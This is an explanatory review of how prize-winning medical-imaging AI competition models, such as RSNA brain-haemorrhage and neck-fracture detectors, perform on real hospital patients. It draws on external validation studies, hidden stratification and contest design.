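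Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were harder. They made three versions of the new test set, choosing images by how many of the hired labellers had agreed that the object was there. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 12 points lower on the version with the least agreement, 3 points lower on the middle version and 2 points higher on the version with the most. They could not rule out adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

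*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) partly supports the post. It rescored models on the original photographs with corrected labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, gains on the old labels closely tracked gains on the new ones, but the link was weaker among the more accurate half. Some of the improvement in the more accurate models may therefore have come from learning the original labellers' habits.

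Moritz Hardt, who devised the Ladder with Blum, later helped test whether architectures, and not just particular trained models, would keep their order on very different images. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt collected a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different kinds of object, taken from the web and labelled automatically from captions. They trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracies were much lower than on ImageNet, but the nine finished in the same order, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion as on ImageNet. This fits Oakden-Rayner's concession, in her disclaimer, that contests can produce good architectures. However, Salaudeen and Hardt chose architectures that had each marked a notable advance, so the result is weak evidence about hundreds of entries separated by fractions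 of a point. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that ImageNet rankings are largely stable, but that finer comparisons depend on how one measures performance.

### The case from Kaggle's staff

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt warns that this stability may not last in the era of language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it resembles the test. A weaker model may rank above a stronger one because it was trained on more text like the test.

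In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that leakage, where test material gets into a model's training data, is a central problem in evaluating generative AI. They propose competitions as the answer because organisers have long experience of preventing leakage to stop contestants from cheating. All eleven authors worked for Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they had an interest in the conclusion. Their argument still has some merit, since a fresh, hidden test is harder to leak than questions that have been online for years.

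It concerns generative AI, though, and how to keep a test fair. A contest can keep its answers secret and still have too few cases to identify the best entry. And if a contest draws its test cases from the same hospitals as its training data, as the haemorrhage contest did, even a fairly earned score does not show how the model would perform elsewhere.

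## How winning models perform on hospital patients

In Oakden-Rayner's imaginary population, three in five bleeds are inside the brain tissue. Suppose one model finds 95 per cent of bleeds outside the tissue but only 60 per cent of those inside, while a second finds 85 per cent of both. The second is better for this population because it finds 85 per cent of all bleeds, while the first finds 74 per cent. But on a test set where four in five bleeds are outside the tissue, the first model wins because it finds 88 per cent of all bleeds, while the second still finds 85 per cent.

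A contest can rank its entries correctly on its own test cases and still rank a model higher than one that would do better in a hospital. How much this matters depends on how far contest test sets differ from real patients.

### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the same month as the post, examined a collapsed-lung detector trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the detector's mistakes and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed often had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then sorted all the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

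The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure of 0.87 mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The patients who most needed a detector were the untreated ones, whose lives were at risk. (The three figures do not quite fit together, as an 80/20 mix should give about 0.91 overall if the healthy X-rays were the same throughout, but the gap between the two groups is large.)

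Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. A single label covers several distinct groups of patients, and a good average hides a poor result in one of them. They found it again in a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, which caught 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 90 per cent of the subtle ones. Some of these gaps are harmless. On MURA, a bone X-ray ranking in the post, a model did much worse on worn joints than on other abnormalities, but worn joints are rarely urgent.

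None of these models won a contest, and the problem affects any test set with coarse labels. Developers can reduce it once someone has noticed it. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems developed without any images that showed drains, and both had AUCs above 0.94. Noticing the problem is harder, because the groups in which a model fails do not always match the information developers have, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out.

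### The haemorrhage data at a Toronto hospital

The contest that prompted the post led to a direct test on hospital patients. In *A Real-World Demonstration of Machine Learning Generalizability*, Salehinejad, Kitamura and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the contest's 21,784 training examinations and scored it on the 3,528 that the organisers had set aside. They then carried out an external validation, a test of the finished model on patients from a different place or time. They used all 5,965 head CT scans without contrast dye that the emergency department of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto performed in 2019, and excluded none for poor image quality.

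The model's sensitivity, the share of scans with a bleed that it flagged, fell from 98.8 to 91.3 per cent. Its specificity, the share of scans without a bleed that it correctly passed, fell from 98.0 to 94.1 per cent. AUC fell from 98.4 to 95.4 per cent, but this probably understates the drop, because the team seems to have calculated the two figures differently. On the contest data, the reported AUC for every type of bleed equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as it would if the team had used yes-or-no answers instead of the model's probabilities. The hospital AUCs do not. The average of sensitivity and specificity, which is comparable across both sets, fell from 98.4 to 92.7 per cent.

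Over the year, the model missed 59 of 674 scans with bleeds and raised 313 false alarms, fewer than one a day. When neuroradiologists reviewed the 59 misses, they could not agree that 17 of them showed a bleed, even with later scans. Many of the others showed thin layers of blood on the brain's surface, which often need no operation. The model also detected two bleeds that radiologists had missed.

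The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged scans that actually show a bleed, fell from 96.5 to 66.3 per cent, partly because bleeds were rarer in the emergency department (11 per cent of scans) than in the contest's test set (35 per cent). If the model had kept its contest accuracy, the lower rate of bleeds alone would have reduced the figure to about 86 per cent. The other 20 points came mainly from the higher rate of false alarms.

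The model was worst at epidural bleeds, which collect between the skull and the brain's outer lining. It identified only 7 of 25 at the hospital, and had identified only 5 of 23 in the contest's own test cases. Only 354 of the 8,889 training scans with bleeds included an epidural one, and the test set had too few to affect the overall score. The result is close to Oakden-Rayner's imaginary example, because a high average concealed a type of bleed that the model could barely recognise. The model may still have flagged some of the other 18 hospital scans as another type of bleed, which would have been enough to alert a radiologist.

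Salehinejad and colleagues' model very probably began as a contest entry, though they do not describe it as one. Contest code by a contestant called Appian, published as *RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, uses the same two neural networks, trains each on the same number of divisions of the data, and passes their output to the same three programs for a final decision. A page with the same title on the website of Albumentations, an image-processing library, lists Appian in eleventh place and records that the entrant declined a prize. Appian does not appear on RSNA's list of prize-winners. If the match is right, the model came from one of the leading teams among 1,345, but not from the winner.

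The hospital began using the model in autumn 2020, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI solutions making their way through DI departments* (2021). Before then, the radiologist Errol Colak had read emergency scans in the order they arrived, and sometimes found a brain bleed hours into the list. Colak (2023) gives the results from the 5,965 scans in *Automated Detection and Classification of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Head Computed Tomography* and explains that the software now alerts radiologists by phone message and email. In June 2024 the software was still in use and correctly identified more than 85 per cent of bleeds, according to *How AI is changing the face of trauma care* (2024), published by Unity Health Toronto, which runs the hospital.

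This is strong evidence against the claim in the post's title. The model was good by Oakden-Rayner's definition, since it detected haemorrhages in a full year of emergency patients whose scans had not been used to develop it. However, its developers tested it themselves, and at only one hospital.

### Seven prize-winning neck-fracture models

In 2022, RSNA ran a Kaggle contest to detect neck fractures on CT scans, with 883 teams and 3,112 scans from 12 institutions. Lee, Flanders and colleagues (2024) reported in *Performance of the Winning Algorithms of the RSNA 2022 Cervical Spine Fracture* that the eight winning models had an average AUC of 0.96, and called for further study of how the models would perform in a clinic.

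Hu, Patel, Ball and their co-authors carried out that study at St. Michael's and published it as *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture* (2024). They ran the models on neck scans from a full year of adult emergency cases, again without exclusions. They could test only seven of the eight, because the second-placed team's published code and notes did not reproduce its contest score. That model is of little use to a hospital if other researchers cannot rebuild it.

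The contest organisers had removed scans made with contrast dye, which makes blood vessels easier to see. Trauma patients often receive the dye as part of a full-body scan, so the hospital's cases included scans with and without it. The table gives the average for the seven models, with the range in brackets where the models varied widely.

| | Contest test set | Hospital, no dye | Hospital, with dye |
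|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a fracture | 46% | 4.2% | 14.5% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.89 (0.79–0.92) | 0.88 (0.76–0.94) |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 67.0% (30.9–80.0%) | 81.9% (42.7–100%) |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 92.9% (82.1–99.0%) | 72.1% (16.4–92.8%) |
| Positive predictive value | 93.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% |

The dye caused many false alarms because a small bright vessel beside the spine can look like a chip of bone. The contest had left out scans with dye. They were a minority of the hospital's scans but made up 75 of the 130 that showed fractures.

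The table's worst-looking result, the fall in positive predictive value, is its weakest evidence about the models. Most of the fall arises because fractures were rarer in the hospital, where 7 per cent of all scans showed one, than in the contest. Suppose a model with the average contest sensitivity and specificity reads 1,000 scans. If 460 have fractures, as in the contest, it flags 401 of them and raises 31 false alarms, so 93 per cent of its alerts are right. If 70 have fractures, it flags 61 and raises 53 false alarms, so 54 per cent of its alerts are right. At the 4.2 per cent found on scans without dye, the figure would be about 40 per cent, not far above the 35.3 per cent that Hu and colleagues observed.

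On scans without dye, the type the teams had trained on, the average model went from missing one fracture in eight to missing one in three. Rarer fractures do not explain this drop in sensitivity, because sensitivity depends only on scans that show a fracture. The models often missed fractures in patients with worn or thinning bones. Overall accuracy rose slightly even as sensitivity fell, from 91.0 to 91.8 per cent. A program that called all these scans normal would have scored 95.8 per cent, more than six of the seven models.

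Contest scores also did not predict which model would fail. All seven had AUCs between 0.95 and 0.97 on the contest's test set, but the fifth-placed model dropped to 0.79 on the hospital's scans without dye and found only 17 of the 55 fractures. The seventh-placed model found 44. The contest's winner did fairly well, with an AUC of 0.91 on these scans and 0.94 on scans with dye, the highest of the seven. Its sensitivity without dye was only 65.5 per cent, although with just 55 fractures the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 77 per cent.

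Hu and colleagues conclude, with some justification, that the models showed "high performance" and deserve further evaluation as support tools. A commercial neck-fracture detector had a sensitivity of 91.7 per cent in its submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but only 76 and 54.9 per cent when two outside groups tested it. The contest models therefore perform about as well as a product hospitals can already buy. A neuroradiologist also reviewed 116 apparent false alarms and found that 10 were real fractures the reporting radiologists had missed.

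The authors had a stake in the contest. Eight of them had also written the report on its results, and four others have names that match those on winning entries. RSNA, which ran the contest, also publishes the journal. The authors did publish every model's results, including the bad ones.

The same results look much less favourable when compared with those of radiologists, who detect 88 to 93 per cent of neck fractures in the studies that Hu and colleagues cite. None of the seven models came close to that on scans without dye, and none was fit to read scans alone. Moving suspicious scans to the front of the queue is less demanding, because a radiologist still reads every scan and one with a missed fracture is just not moved forward. Some of the models might be good enough for that, as long as radiologists do not start to read unflagged scans less carefully.

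The authors note that the test was not fully external, because St. Michael's had supplied some of the contest's data, though from other patients. Performance might drop more at a hospital that had no part in the contest.

### A product and a method that came from contests

MammoScreen, a breast-cancer detection product, is another counterexample to the post's title and to its closing claim that competitions are not for developing useful models. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports that MammoScreen originated in the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge and that its makers later developed it into a product that the FDA cleared. Because of that later development, the example fits the milder wording in the post's disclaimer, which concerns the particular implementation a team submits. FDA clearance also does not prove that patients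 benefit. The older breast-screening software described in Oakden-Rayner's thesis was also widely used before its lack of benefit became clear.

Reinke and colleagues also credit contests with nnU-Net, a method for building outlining models that adapts its settings to each new dataset. This example contradicts a different claim in the post, that contests "don't even really reveal useful techniques". The disclaimer is again easier to defend than the post, because in it Oakden-Rayner accepts that contests can produce good architectures. A hospital that wants to use nnU-Net still has to train a model with it and test the result.

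RSNA's 2023 contest on screening mammograms drew 1,687 teams. *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer* (Chen, Partridge and colleagues, August 2025) reported the results. In its press release, RSNA (2025) described the performance as excellent, with few women called back unnecessarily. Combining the leading algorithms came close to human-level accuracy, according to RSNA's summary of the study. If combining entries gives the best result, it matters less which of them came first. Chen told AuntMinnie, in *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*, that the results highlight "the growing readiness of AI to support breast cancer screening programs". But Chen and colleagues scored the algorithms on the contest's own evaluation data, so their study, unlike the Toronto studies, cannot show whether the algorithms would keep that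 accuracy elsewhere.

RSNA's contests are also unusually large. Reinke and colleagues reviewed 249 contests from 2018 to 2023, comprising 458 tasks. The median task had data from a single centre and 102 test cases, while the median for RSNA's contests was 570 test cases. About 70 per cent of tasks used data from the United States, and 1 per cent used data from Africa. The organisers of about half the tasks did not report how they had selected the cases, so nobody can judge whether the mix resembles a hospital's. The Toronto results may therefore make medical contests as a whole look better than they are.

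### From accuracy to benefit

A hospital has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the software raises an alert. Contests scored by AUC or log-loss do not require one. Hu and colleagues set each model's threshold on the contest's public test cases and kept it for the hospital's scans. On scans with dye, the sixth-placed model flagged 448 of 521, including all 75 that showed fractures. Its AUC of 0.87 shows that it could still distinguish many fractures from healthy necks, so a higher threshold would have removed many false alarms. A hospital must collect and label its own scans before it can make that adjustment.

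Shang (2025) notes in *An Effective Transformer-based Solution for RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection Competition* that the top haemorrhage entries each combined between 7 and 31 models. Combining models can win a contest by a tiny margin, but a hospital has to pay for the extra computing on every scan. This expense does not necessarily rule a model out, since the neck-fracture models took only 10 to 30 seconds per scan.

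Some organisers have changed their rules to discourage heavy combinations of models. The Universal UltraSound Image Challenge 2025 (UUSIC25), for example, based 30 per cent of each entry's score on running time and memory. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* that the winner needed 0.59 gigabytes of memory, while the fastest entry needed 12.41. The winner came first at outlining organs and second on efficiency, but fifth at diagnosis.

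UUSIC25 also kept all 512 images from one Dutch hospital out of training. The top model's AUC for identifying the molecular type of a breast cancer was 0.571 on images from hospitals represented in the training data and 0.508 on the Dutch ones. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the model had little ability to lose, though Lin and colleagues present the drop as a failure to carry over to a new hospital. The contest's design was better than this result suggests, because it included a test at an unseen hospital, which most contests lack.

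Even an accurate model helps patients only if it changes what doctors do in time. At St. Michael's, an alert can get a scan with a brain bleed read hours sooner when the queue is long, but it saves almost no time when a radiologist is about to open the scan anyway. Salehinejad and colleagues wrote that the ideal next step would be a controlled trial at several hospitals, which could measure how quickly patients got their reports and how they fared. Unity Health Toronto (2024), in a list of its AI projects, credits another tool with reducing cases of low blood sugar by more than 30 per cent on the wards that use it. For the brain-bleed detector, it reports only the share of bleeds the tool finds.
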